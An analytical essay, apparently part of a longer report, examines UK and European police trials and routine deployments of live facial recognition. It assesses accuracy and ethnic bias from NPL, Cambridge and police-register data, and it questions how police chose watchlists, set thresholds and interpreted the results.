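The Home Office paid for most of the South Wales trials on condition that the force commissioned an independent evaluation. *An evaluation of South Wales Police's use of automated facial recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) covered May 2017 to March 2018. The three Cardiff University researchers studied both the live system and the force's retrospective searches, and ran a small controlled field trial. The live deployments included football and rugby internationals, with much larger crowds than the Met usually faced. The force sorted the people it was looking for into red, amber and green watchlists by how dangerous it considered them.

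The early results were bad. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, the South Wales Police system wrongly matched more than 2,000 people, according to the Bailiwick Express. Its accuracy improved when the force changed the algorithm. Biometric Update's *South Wales Police facial recognition system accuracy improving but in-the-wild results lag* gives confirmed match rates of 26% and 22% after the improvements, and a potential accuracy of 76% in the field trial. Crowds, poor light, hats, glasses and fast walking made matching harder.

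It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the new algorithm, because officers were becoming more familiar with the system over the same months and the force was changing its watchlists. The early lists included poor images from social media, which reduced accuracy, and police changed the lists after the field trial tested image quality. Davies and colleagues concluded that the size and composition of the watchlist seemed to matter but could not say exactly how or why. They recommended that police publish their decisions about both. They would have had to run the old and new software on the same footage with the same list to separate the algorithm's effect from the list's.

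Their definition of an error makes the results look better than the Essex method would, because it assumes the officer compared the pictures correctly. In London, officers judged 26 alerts credible, but identity checks confirmed only eight of them. If Welsh officers were no better at comparing faces, some of the alerts counted as correct were wrong.

Davies and colleagues were more favourable than Fussey and Murray. They found that the technology could help police identify suspects whom they would probably not otherwise have found, but that this would take considerable investment and changes to police procedures. The force called the evaluation a "balanced perspective", according to BBC News' *Police facial recognition 'needs considerable investment'*. Much of the difference between the two studies may be because the Cardiff team mainly asked whether the system could be made useful, while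 the Essex team mainly asked whether the police were justified in using it. Neither team showed that the technology reduced crime. The South Wales force had named crime prevention as an aim, but the Cardiff researchers could not measure any effect.

### Trials or deployments?

Yeung and Li argue that an "operational trial", in which police look for people they actually want to arrest, is really a deployment. By Yeung and Li's count, the Met approached people after alerts 27 times across its ten London trials and made nine arrests. Those people faced the same consequences as in any police operation. In Berlin and Nice, police or local authorities searched for volunteers instead, though other passengers in Berlin also passed the cameras.

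They also argue that the trials neglected the technology's effects on people. By their account, Berlin and Nice mainly tested how accurately the software matched faces, while London and South Wales tested whether police could use it to find and arrest wanted people. None of the four programmes set out to measure harm. The Met claimed that the cameras would reassure residents, but it based its community impact assessments for Stratford on police statistics and intelligence, without asking residents. Fussey and Murray discovered the problems with consent and unnecessary stops by being present, as the trial was not designed to find them.

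The London deployments could still count as trials even though they led to real arrests. Late-stage drug trials treat real patients, and a test with volunteers cannot show whether police will catch more wanted people. The Met's evaluators similarly said that their one volunteer-only test offered only limited lessons for policing. But they ran it in April 2019, after all ten operational deployments, whereas drug developers test on volunteers before patients. Yeung and Li propose the same sequence for AI, from the laboratory to volunteers in the field, then closely monitored use on the public, and finally monitoring after adoption. If the Met had started with volunteers, it could have learned how often the system was wrong before officers began stopping strangers.

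The London trials could produce some evidence about missed matches, although Yeung and Li say they could not. Fussey and Murray record that the Met ran a second watchlist of police staff and others involved in the trials to monitor the system's performance. Police use such watchlists to estimate missed matches.

A better test of whether these were trials is whether any result could have ended the programme. The Met would have needed a claim that the results could disprove, such as that a team with LFR arrests more people wanted for violence per officer-hour than the same team working from the same list without it. It would have needed comparable days without the cameras and enough deployments to show a difference, since eight correct matches were too few. It would also have needed a stopping rule, such as suspending the trial after a set number of wrongful stops, and an independent body to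 publish the results before anyone decided on adoption. To measure the social effects, it could have surveyed residents before and after and counted the people who turned away from the cameras.

The Met's evaluation plan covered what performance the force could expect, which factors influenced it, and which useful features the software lacked. It set no level of performance below which the Met would abandon the technology. During the trials, the force kept a log of lessons, improved its handheld devices and briefings, and changed its watchlist criteria. These changes were sensible and taught the Met how to use the technology, but they did not help the force decide whether it should do so.

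In January 2020, six months after Fussey and Murray had called for a halt, the Met announced that it would use LFR permanently. Yeung and Li say it did so without referring to the findings of its trials. They suspect that the word "trial" served mainly to calm the public while people got used to the cameras, though the evidence for that motive is circumstantial. The force had also commissioned an evaluation from the National Physical Laboratory, which concluded that LFR would help stop dangerous offenders. Yeung and Li criticise that conclusion for comparing the cost of LFR arrests with that of manhunts for single dangerous suspects, and for leaving out the cost of the equipment. Whatever the Met intended, calling the deployments trials allowed it to start without a published policy and gain experience that later made permanent use easier. The trials were a weak limit because they had no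 conditions for failure, and they lasted until the force chose to replace them.

EU law makes the same route harder because the AI Act requires anyone testing a listed high-risk system in real-world conditions to get the market surveillance authority to approve a plan. Yeung and Li want the European Commission to insist that these plans state the purpose and the criteria for success in advance.

Better-designed trials would still not guarantee that the evidence decides whether LFR is adopted. Germany's interior ministry declared the Berlin trial a success, but in January 2020, the month the Met adopted LFR, it decided not to install the technology at stations for the time being and to put up more ordinary cameras instead.

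## Controlled tests of accuracy and bias

At Südkreuz station in Berlin, unlike in London, the testers knew which people the cameras should recognise, so they could count missed matches as well as false alerts. Such a test can also compare both kinds of error between men and women or between ethnic groups.

### Berlin and Nice

Around 300 commuters took part in the Berlin test, which the German federal police ran in 2017 and 2018 with software from three suppliers. The interior ministry reported a hit rate of more than 80%, with false alerts for fewer than 0.1% of faces. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, accused the ministry of making the results look better than they were. In the first phase, the best of the three systems had a hit rate of only about 69%. At a false alert rate of 0.1%, a station with 90,000 travellers a day would have about 90 false alerts daily.

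The city of Nice tested a system on about 50 volunteers at its carnival in 2019 and reported success in every scenario. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, objected that the city's report lacked the figures needed to check this. The sample was also very small, so even a system that found all 50 people could have a true miss rate of nearly 6%. Neither city produced usable figures on bias.

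### The NEC system in London and Cardiff

Mansfield's team at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) designed its 2023 test of NeoFace, the software used by the Met and South Wales Police, to measure bias as well as accuracy. The team recruited 405 people from agencies that supply film extras and from the police cadets. These volunteers joined the crowds at five real deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Most walked past the cameras about ten times, which gave some 4,000 chances to recognise them. The team later replayed the video against 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from three broad ethnic groups. It added the volunteers' photographs to this list to count misses and left them out to count false alerts.

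| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR with 178,000 images | Volunteers wrongly flagged (Black / Asian / white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 22 / 8 / 3 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 11 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 4 / 2 / 0 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 3 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Scaled down to a watchlist of 10,000, the false alert rate at a threshold of 0.60 is about 1 in 6,000. An earlier version of NeoFace, tested with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000, detected 72% of the people on them and had a false alert rate of about 1 in 1,000. The headline detection rate of 89% is slightly high because Mansfield loosened the face detection settings after seeing the first results, then measured the improvement on the same footage.

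At thresholds below 0.60, false alerts were unequally distributed across demographic groups. Black volunteers made 29% of the walks but were 22 of the 33 people wrongly flagged at 0.56, a statistically significant difference. Mansfield therefore recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where operations allow.

The Met has cited the study as evidence that its system is free of bias. An academic quoted in The Guardian's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* (2025) replied that the sample was too small to support that claim, and the counts are consistent with this objection. At 0.60 with the looser settings, the system wrongly flagged seven people, none of them white, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks. If ethnicity made no difference, this would happen only about 2% of the time. Because this comparison was chosen after seeing the data,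 it doesn't prove bias at 0.60, but it gives little support to the Met's claim that there is none.

According to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, no law or formal policy requires a particular threshold. South Wales Police usually use 0.62, while the Met's Lindsey Chiswick suggested that lower thresholds might help in an emergency such as a terrorist attack. Lowering the threshold would make the system more likely to flag innocent Black people at a time when officers were already alarmed.

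### Two tests of the Essex system

Essex Police began regular deployments in August 2024 with different software, Corsight's Apollo 4. At first the force had little evidence about the software. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Essex said it would use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to treat groups equally, a figure that came from the test of NeoFace and has no meaning on Corsight's scale.

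The force also relied on results passed on by the supplier. In *Equality impact assessment*, the force's own analysis of how the technology affects different groups, Jennings (2026) gives false match rates, attributed to NIST, of 11 in 10,000 for Black women and 5 in 10,000 for white women. Jennings, the officer who authorises deployments, subtracts one rate from the other and calls the difference the lowest bias of any algorithm submitted. Dividing the rates shows that Black women were about twice as likely to be falsely matched. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST held no information to support the supplier's accuracy figures or its claim about bias.

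Essex Police then commissioned two tests. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge sent actors past the force's vans, and NPL ran its 2022 footage through Corsight's software.

| | NPL | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 401 | 188 |
| Where and when | London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 | Chelmsford, February 2025 |
| How the software saw them | Saved video, replayed | Live, from Essex vans |
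| TPIR at threshold 55 | 89% | 50.7% |
| Black volunteers compared with others | Found slightly more often, not significant | Found more often, significant |

National Physical Laboratory testers calculated a false alert rate of 0.017%, or 1 in 5,700, for a list of 18,000 images by taking a tenth of the rate they observed with 180,000 images. The larger list produced seven false alerts in about 4,000 walks, or 0.17%. Seven is a small number to base a rate on, especially as three people caused all of the alerts. The published rates imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them.

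In Chelmsford too, false alerts were very rare, but the system missed about half the people it was supposed to find and was more likely to find men than women.

### Why 89% became 51%

No one has shown why the detection rates differ so much. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the committee that advises Essex's public services on data suggested that the force bring NPL and Cambridge together to find the cause. There are several likely reasons in how the two tests were designed.

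Image quality is probably the largest source of difference between the tests' results. In his 2023 study, Mansfield searched the same custody database with about 4,000 ordinary photographs of his volunteers, and NeoFace ranked the right person first every time. The same algorithm missed 11% of those people on video. When heat broke the cameras in Cardiff and the team quickly installed a replacement, the faces were smaller and less frontal, and recognition dropped until Mansfield changed the settings. Corsight's detection rate in the NPL replay ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus, and all of NPL's filming days were bright and sunny. In the Cambridge test, actors walked in February past cameras that Essex Police had set up itself. The force and its supplier have since changed the camera settings and raised the minimum face size.

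Poor pictures can raise false alerts as well as misses. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta and Pangelinan, 2023) found that blurring a photograph or reducing its resolution can significantly increase the rate at which a search returns the wrong person. Under those conditions, the gap between men and women was much larger than the gap between African-American and Caucasian faces. Tests on sharp pictures may therefore understate both the errors and how much they differ between groups.

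People's behaviour may also affect the results. NPL asked its volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached, but let them wear hats and sunglasses. One of the Cambridge researchers' questions was about covered faces, so some of their actors presumably passed with part of the face hidden.

After its first false alert, in Southend in October 2024, Essex Police replayed that day's video at a threshold of 40. The live system had flagged five people at 55, one of them wrongly. The replay flagged the same five and four more, who appeared to be on the watchlist, though Jennings calls the visual comparison inconclusive. If they were, the live system had found four of the eight watchlisted people detected in the replay. That is half, as in Chelmsford, whereas the NPL results imply that lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 should add only six percentage points to the share found. Eight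 people are far too few to settle the matter, but on this evidence the Cambridge figure is the better guide to how Essex's vans were performing at the time. NPL's figure is better for comparing one product with another, because NPL tested both on the same crowd.

Even the Cambridge test may have been easier than real policing. NPL used reference photographs taken the same day, and volunteers in any test can sit for a good picture, but the police's photograph of a wanted person may be a custody image several years old.

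Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* repeats a company announcement that, after deployments resumed in April 2026, the system scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, all correct. Those figures don't show how many wanted people the system missed. It would have missed about 21 if it finds 89% of them, and about 168 if it finds 50.7%.

### Why only one study called the gap significant

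Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, the force's account of how it chose its threshold, notes that both studies found the software best at recognising Black men, but only Cambridge found the disparity statistically significant. By convention, a difference is significant if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time when the groups were really the same. In the NPL test, the system found 90.8% of Black volunteers and 87.6% of white volunteers at threshold 55, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. In Chelmsford the gap was about ten percentage points.

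Much of the contrast may come from where the threshold falls among the volunteers' scores. If half the scores fall below it, as in Chelmsford, many lie close to it, so a small difference between groups moves many people across. If nearly everyone scores well above it, the same difference moves few. Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and one group scores higher by a quarter of a standard deviation. When the software finds 50% of the lower-scoring group, it finds about 60% of the other. When it finds 89% of the lower-scoring group, it finds about 93% of the other. The same flaw in the software could therefore produce a gap of ten percentage points on the street in Chelmsford and four in the NPL replay.

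The NPL result is also compatible with a real gap. Its published margins of error put the true difference between Black and white volunteers between about one point in favour of white people and seven in favour of Black people. The gap between Black men (94.3%) and white men (86.5%) is about three times its standard error, so a test of that pair alone would have been significant. That gap could be a fluke, because it was picked as the widest of 15 possible gaps after the results were known, and more Black volunteers than usual attended on the day the system worked best. Still, the Cambridge study also found an advantage for Black people and for men, with different volunteers in a different town.

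NPL's finding that the system is "equitable" at 55 means less than it seems to, because its criteria count a difference as equitable if it is not statistically significant. This makes a small test easier to pass than a large one.

The problem is worse for false alerts because there were so few. Two of the three volunteers wrongly flagged at 55 were Black, but the imbalance would have been statistically significant only if all three had been. If Black volunteers were five times as likely as others to draw a false alert, all three would be Black only about 28% of the time, so NPL would usually have missed a bias of that size.

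Jennings summarises the Cambridge study as finding no disparity in incorrect identifications. But Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* quotes a passage about the six people the system misidentified. Four were Black, though only a quarter of the participants were, and Bland and Verrey thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone". If race made no difference, the chance of four or more out of six would be about 4%. This is weak evidence, but it agrees with NPL's results at lower thresholds, and the force should not have reported it as no disparity.

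False alerts do look rare in real deployments. At the NPL rate, scaled to Essex's usual list of about 2,000 images, the 2.6 million faces the force had scanned by February 2026 would have produced roughly 50 false alerts, but the force recorded four. One reason may be that Essex is mostly white, and the system wrongly flagged no white volunteers at a threshold of 55. Another may be that a system that misses half the faces it should recognise is probably also failing to compare many strangers' faces.

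### Fair in false alerts, unequal in detection

A false alert comes from comparing pictures of two different people, and a correct one from comparing two pictures of the same person. Software can give Black men higher similarity scores when both pictures show the same man, but not when they show different people. Wanted Black men would then be more likely to trigger an alert than other wanted people, even though innocent passers-by of all groups faced the same risk of a false alert.

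Suppose 100 wanted Black people and 100 wanted white people pass a camera. The system finds 60 of the Black people and 50 of the white people, and police stop nobody by mistake. Black people are half of the wanted people who passed but 55% of those stopped, and a wanted Black person was 20% more likely to be caught than a wanted white person. If Black people are already over-represented on the watchlist, the two effects multiply.

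People who have done the same thing should face the same chance of arrest, and Bland told Wilding and Booth that the higher chance for Black offenders called for further investigation. Police had a reason to stop all 110 people, which is a fair answer to the charge of wrongful stops, and one could argue that the remedy is to catch more white suspects. For people police want to protect, however, being harder to detect is a disadvantage. If the system is better at finding men, as in Chelmsford, it is more likely to fail to detect a missing woman than a missing man.

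Changing the threshold moves the inequality from one kind of error to the other, as in the NPL results for Corsight. The false alert rates below are for the full list of 180,000 images and would be about 90 times lower for a list of 2,000.

| Threshold | Black men found | White men found | Black women wrongly flagged | White women wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 99% | 94% | 10.2% | 0.2% |
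| 45 | 97% | 92% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 50 | 96% | 89% | 2.7% | 0% |
| 55 | 94% | 86% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 60 | 92% | 83% | 0.3% | 0% |

A lower threshold narrows the gap in detection between groups of wanted men, because the system finds nearly all of them, but it exposes innocent Black women to more false alerts. Bland and Verrey suggested a threshold below 55, according to Essex Police's web page on its deployments, while NPL found that false alerts differed significantly by ethnicity at 50 and below. Each recommendation makes sense for the error that most worried the researchers who made it.

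Essex kept its threshold at 55 on the advice of Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser. He calculated from the NPL data that a threshold of 51 would find 1.7% more people but raise false alarms by 0.23%, and he doubted the change was worthwhile. His false alarm figure is for a list of 180,000 images. With Essex's list and its average of 34,000 faces per deployment, the lower threshold would produce about one extra false alert per deployment and find one extra wanted person every eleven deployments. Taylor was right on those numbers, but the Essex system has recorded far fewer false alerts than NPL's rate predicts and may miss far more people. If both are true, a lower threshold looks considerably better.

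The length and make-up of the watchlist also affect which groups face more errors. At threshold 50, NPL judged Corsight equitable with 1,800 images but inequitable with 18,000. The longer list would raise the false alert rate for Black women to about 1 in 375, well above the College of Policing's suggested limit of 1 in 1,000. A force can therefore fail a fairness test it had passed just by adding names to the watchlist.

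Both NPL studies used a list balanced by sex and ethnicity, unlike real custody photographs. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) found that in one-to-one comparisons, false matches were almost four times as likely between two women as between two men, but that men became the disadvantaged group when they made up most of the list. Mansfield suggested that police could use photographs of volunteers to estimate the false alert rates for a particular watchlist before deploying it. Essex Police would need demographic data on its watchlists to see where any imbalance came from, but it does not collect this data apart from occasional deep-dive analysis.

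### Accuracy and the spread of the technology

Even perfect software would leave most of the problems that Fussey and Murray saw in London. The software correctly matched the 15-year-old boy stopped in Romford, but his case was already closed. Accuracy tests measure whether the system finds the people on a list, not whether police should have listed them or whether finding them justified scanning everyone else. They also don't measure any benefit. Cambridge researchers studied crime separately and, according to Big Brother Watch, found no noticeable effect during or after deployments.

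Supporters of LFR argue that better accuracy removes the main objection to it. Academic researchers writing in Policing Insight, a trade publication, point out that the 16 leading algorithms in NIST's tests miss fewer than 1% of people when false positives are held at 0.3%, and that humans make far more mistakes at the same kind of task. This is a serious argument for anyone worried about wrongful stops, and NeoFace has improved since the first trials. But a false positive rate of 0.3% would produce 60 false alerts in a crowd of 20,000, and NIST's rankings provide little evidence of how accurate a system is when police run it from a van in winter.

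The opposing argument is that errors were the main limit on police use of the technology, and that police will scan more people as errors disappear. False alerts increase with the number of faces scanned and the length of the watchlist, so a more accurate system leaves room to expand both. Mansfield's figures imply that the false match rate per comparison fell by a factor of 15 to 30 from the earlier NeoFace to the version he tested. A force could use the whole improvement to reduce mistakes, or it could scan five times as many people against a watchlist three times as long without producing more false alerts than before.

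LFR is spreading. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports that at least four English regional forces used it for the first time within six months, with no dedicated law in place. According to Computer Weekly, the government plans to increase the number of vans from 10 to 50. This growth is consistent with the second argument but doesn't prove it, because government money would encourage forces to buy vans whether or not the software had improved.

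Essex Police stopped deploying its live facial recognition vans in August 2025 over false alerts and possible bias, asked its supplier to change the software, and resumed in April 2026 at the same threshold. Objections to scanning 2.5 million people had not stopped the deployments, but doubts about accuracy did for about seven months.

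## What police deployment records show

The main evidence on routine use of live facial recognition, which began in London in February 2020, is the deployment registers that some police forces publish. The researchers who watched the trials and the laboratories that tested the software did not study routine use. Each register entry gives a deployment's place, date and duration, the size of the watchlist, and the number of alerts and arrests. Police write the entries, so outsiders can rarely check them, but the entries are detailed enough to test some of what forces claim.

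The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 295 deployments up to 16 October. The deployment totals for 2020 to 2025 come from Garbett (2026), *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, a report by a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology. The 2024 figures for faces and arrests come from an earlier London Assembly data release, which also places one deployment in 2020 instead of 2022. The face counts for 2023 and 2025 cover only part of each year and come from Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) and the local news site South West Londoner. Dashes mark figures missing from these sources.

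| Period | Deployments | Faces scanned | Watchlist size | Threshold | Alerts | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials, 2016–19 | 10 | about 18,260 | 42 to 2,401 | — | 150 | 34 of 42 unconfirmed in the last six | 9 |
| 2020–22 | 9 | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| 2023 | 23 | nearly 250,000 by November | — | — | — | — | — |
| 2024 | 180 | 891,748 | — | — | — | — | 575 |
| 2025 | 231 | over 3.5 million by early December | — | usually 0.64 | — | 0.56% of alerts | 1,130 |
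| 2026, to 16 October | 295 | about 4.65 million | 14,874 to 18,800 | 0.64 | 2,878 | 17 | 1,496 |

The Met deployed live facial recognition every 16 days in 2023 and slightly more than once a day in 2026. Between 2024 and 2025, deployments rose by 28%, while faces scanned roughly quadrupled and arrests about doubled. The Met made one arrest for every 1,550 faces scanned in 2024 and one for every 3,100 in 2026. Busier sites probably explain part of this drop in the arrest rate, since the average deployment scanned about 5,000 faces in 2024 and nearly 16,000 in 2026. Earlier deployments may also have caught many of the wanted people who were easiest to find.

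The Met cited a £260 million budget shortfall and the loss of 1,400 officers when it announced in August 2025 that it would double its deployments, according to South West Londoner. Opposition from local councils slowed deployments only in some boroughs. Newham's council voted in January 2023 against the technology's use in the borough. By February 2026 Garbett had counted 31 deployments there since the vote, and the 2026 register lists at least 13 more between April and October. Islington's council passed a similar motion in July 2024, and South West Londoner reported no deployments there in 2025. The 2026 register lists at least seven in the borough, at Angel, Highbury Corner and the streets around Arsenal's stadium.

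The register also gives the official purpose of each deployment. In 2026 the Met entered 280 of the 295 under the broadest purpose, "Crime Hotspot", and the other 15 as protective security for events such as Notting Hill Carnival and football matches. It entered none under the purpose closest to the EU's exceptions, acting on specific intelligence about where a wanted person will be. It also entered none under the category for places where missing people are likely to be. Garbett says the Met has never used the missing-people category, and officers told her in 2026 that there were no missing people on the watchlists.

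### One watchlist for the whole of London

The longest watchlist in the trials had 2,401 images. The Met's first list of 2026 had 16,843, the one for Carnival in late August had 18,749, and the last in the register, on 16 October, had 18,561. The lists grew by about 10% over those nine and a half months but shrank for weeks at a time, so Garbett's statement that nearly every list is longer than the one before is no longer quite right.

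The Met says in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* that each deployment in its Croydon pilot used a "bespoke, intelligence-led watchlist". In July 2023 it told a London Assembly member that each list takes into account the intelligence case, purpose and location of the deployment. The list sizes in the register make this hard to believe. On 6 January 2026 the Met checked faces in Ilford, in east London, against 16,843 images, and in Harrow, on the other side of the city, against 16,834. On 4 September the lists at Clapham Junction and Walworth Road each had 18,519 images, and on 22 September those at Tooting and Hammersmith each had 18,461.

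Lists of equal length could still contain different names, but if officers had chosen people for their links to each area, the lengths would differ by hundreds or thousands, not by nine or none. More likely, officers extract everyone in London who qualifies, and the small differences reflect people arrested or added between extractions. Events seem to add a few names to this base. The Carnival list was 220 images longer than the one used in Croydon two days earlier, but the list for an Arsenal match against Chelsea in September was no longer than those for ordinary shopping streets that week.

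The Met could openly make a reasonable case for a single list. Wanted people travel, and someone who missed a court date in Croydon may well shop in Oxford Street. It would be odd for officers to ignore a person they have good grounds to arrest because that person is in the wrong borough. A longer list does little harm to passers-by, because the system scans them anyway and false alerts at a threshold of 0.64 are rare.

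In 2026, a deployment in London produced about ten alerts on average from a watchlist of roughly 18,000 people. Such a list cannot accurately be called targeted. When police choose a place for its crime rate and then look for everyone they want anywhere in London, they have no particular reason to expect any given person on the list to pass. The purpose and location of the deployment then don't limit who is listed, and only the categories in the policy do. Such a list would almost certainly breach the EU's single-target rule.

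As a different measure of poor targeting, Garbett notes that on 18 July 2024 the list had nearly 50 names for every face the cameras scanned. That ratio reflects how quiet the street was more than how well the list was targeted. A better test would compare people with a known link to the area as a share of alerts and as a share of the list. The Met has the addresses to calculate both.

### Who was arrested, and for what

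The Met's only annual report on live facial recognition covers September 2024 to September 2025. In that year, the force carried out 203 deployments, which produced 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). The system scanned 3,147,436 faces and raised ten false alerts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts per face scanned | 10 ÷ 3,147,436 | 0.0003%, or 1 in 315,000 |
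| False alerts as a share of all alerts | 10 ÷ 2,077 | 0.48% |
| Alerts that led to an arrest | 962 ÷ 2,077 | 46% |
| Faces scanned per arrest | 3,147,436 ÷ 962 | about 3,270 |

By either measure, false alerts are far rarer than in the trials, and the improvement has lasted. In 2026 there were 17 false alerts from about 4.65 million faces, almost exactly the same rate. Supporters of LFR are right that it now rarely flags the wrong person in London. The error rates from the trials, which some campaigners still rely on, no longer apply to the current system.

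More than half of the alerts did not end in arrest. Some of the people flagged got away. Computer Weekly's *Met police deploy facial-recognition technology in Oxford Circus* reports that officers lost sight of one of four flagged people in the crowd there in July 2022. Others were on the watchlist because of a court order, not because police wanted to arrest them. At Carnival in 2025, officers stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. Garbett counts 925 people whom police stopped in 2025 without taking further action, though the equivalent column in the 2026 register, "No action", does not show whether an officer spoke to the person.

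Of the 962 people arrested, 549 were wanted by the courts, 347 were wanted by the Met and 85 had breached conditions. These add up to 981, presumably because some people fall into more than one group. The groups don't indicate how serious the offences were, and the Met and its critics describe the same annual report very differently on that point.

The Metropolitan Police stresses in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) that more than a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls, including rape, strangulation and domestic abuse. Garbett stresses that the most common type of offence was theft, including burglary and handling stolen goods, followed by breaches of court orders and bail. There were no arrests for terrorism. Both accounts can be true, because violence against women and girls covers many offences while theft is a single group.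 The share of arrests for such violence can't be compared with the year before, because the Met's 2024 figure of more than 50 out of 540 arrests counted only "serious" offences of this kind (Jacques, 2024, *MPS makes more than 500 arrests this year using LFR technology*).

Some less dramatic categories led to serious results. In July 2025 cameras in Lewisham flagged a registered sex offender who was under an order not to hide his internet history. Officers found a private browsing app on him, and he is serving 20 months in prison. By contrast, a recent Met press release led with a 36-year-old woman wanted for missing a court date over an assault in 2004, when she was probably about 15.

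Most arrests in the two largest groups would be impossible under the EU's exception for suspects, because its list of offences leaves out theft, burglary and breach of bail. These arrests are the clearest sign in the British data of what European police would gain from a wider exception, and so of where pressure to widen it is likely to come from.

### Eight of ten false alerts

Eight of the ten people falsely flagged in the period covered by the annual report were Black. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* quotes the Met's response that the sample was very small and that "any demographic imbalances observed are not statistically significant". That statement includes neither a test nor a comparison group, and whether the imbalance is significant depends almost entirely on the comparison group.

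Suppose the software treats everyone alike and a share *p* of the people scanned are Black. The number of Black people among ten false alerts then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of eight or more is

45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

| Share of people scanned who are Black | Chance of eight or more out of ten |
|---|---|
| 13.5% (the share of London's residents) | about 4 in a million |
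| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |

The result is significant at the usual 5% level unless Black people made up at least 49% of those scanned, or 44% under a stricter test that looks for bias in either direction. The Met does deploy more often in areas with more Black residents. In 2024, 92 of its 180 deployments were in areas where the Black share of the population was above the London average of 13.5%. But if half of the scanning took place in areas at or below that average, the people scanned in the other half would have to be about 75% Black for the overall share to reach 44%. The people scanned may differ from local residents, and busy sites count for more than quiet ones, but shares that high are hard to believe. The Met's claim is therefore very probably wrong when measured against the people it scanned.

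The claim might be right if the Met compared false alerts with correct ones. South West Londoner reports that the force attributes imbalances among alerts to its focus on crime hotspots, and Black people may make up a large share of those the system flags correctly. That comparison would show whether false and correct alerts fall on different groups, but not whether an innocent Black passer-by is more likely to be wrongly flagged than an innocent white one, which is what people mean when they ask whether the system is biased.

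These calculations assume that the false alerts were independent, but two of the ten could have come from one person passing twice. The result is still stronger evidence than Mansfield's laboratory test, which produced no false alerts at 0.64, the setting the Met uses, and so could not detect a disparity there. Three million faces are enough to detect one. If 40% of the people scanned were Black, a Black person's risk of a false alert was about six times everyone else's, and if 13.5% were, it was about 26 times. The risk was tiny in both cases, at most about 1 in 53,000 for a Black person passing once.

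The software need not be the only cause, because the make-up of the watchlist and family resemblance also affect who is falsely flagged. In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after he was matched with his brother, who was on bail accused of seriously injuring Thompson. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court judgment in his case, records that the officers doubted he was the man on the list but made him prove his identity anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The Met says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert, and that in the year of the annual report it stopped six of the ten people, each for less than five minutes. Garbett says Thompson was held for 30 minutes.

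The 2026 register adds 17 false alerts but does not include ethnicity. The Met would need to publish only the ethnicity for those 17 and an estimate of the ethnic makeup of people who walk past its cameras. Combined with the first ten alerts, these data would give a much firmer answer on whether false alerts affect some ethnic groups disproportionately.

### Manchester, Peterborough and the railways

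Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* covers 56 deployments between October 2025 and 2 July 2026. The system scanned 677,763 faces and raised 263 alerts, two of them false. The alerts led to 76 arrests, or one for about every 8,900 faces scanned. Police in London scanned nearly two-thirds fewer faces per arrest.

The force's watchlists had about 3,000 images until December 2025, when it began using much longer ones. The list had 9,233 images on 12 December and more than 13,800 on some days in February and March. Unlike the Met, the force switched between lists of clearly different lengths, sometimes within a week, so grouping the deployments in its register by list length shows what the extra names produced.

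| | Lists of 2,734 to 3,108 | Lists of 8,684 to 13,837 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 14 | 42 |
| Faces scanned per alert | 4,160 | 2,270 |
| Faces scanned per arrest | 8,950 | 8,910 |
| Alerts that ended in arrest | 47% | 25% |
| Alerts with the outcome "other" | 16% | 52% |

The longer lists nearly doubled the rate of alerts but did not raise the rate of arrests. Most of the additional alerts were recorded as "other", a category left undefined in the register. The simplest explanation is that the force added people under court orders or similar conditions, whom officers stop, check and let go. Sites and seasons also changed, and the first group had only 20 arrests, so the equal arrest rates may be partly luck, but the change in outcomes is too large to explain that way. If the explanation is right, the force went from looking mainly for people it wanted to arrest to also checking on people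 it did not, which widened the "people" limit in a way that a casual reader of the register would miss.

The register has no column for a deployment's threshold or purpose, so outsiders can't compare its settings with London's or check whether each use fitted the policy. It also contains errors. For example, the false alert rate for 7 November 2025 is about ten times too high if it is a percentage, as the later Manchester Marathon entry appears to be.

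Cambridgeshire Police used live facial recognition for the first time in 2026 and scanned 56,000 faces in Peterborough (Elworthy, 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*). On 23 April 2026, the Met scanned almost as many in six and a half hours on Tottenham Court Road and made three arrests.

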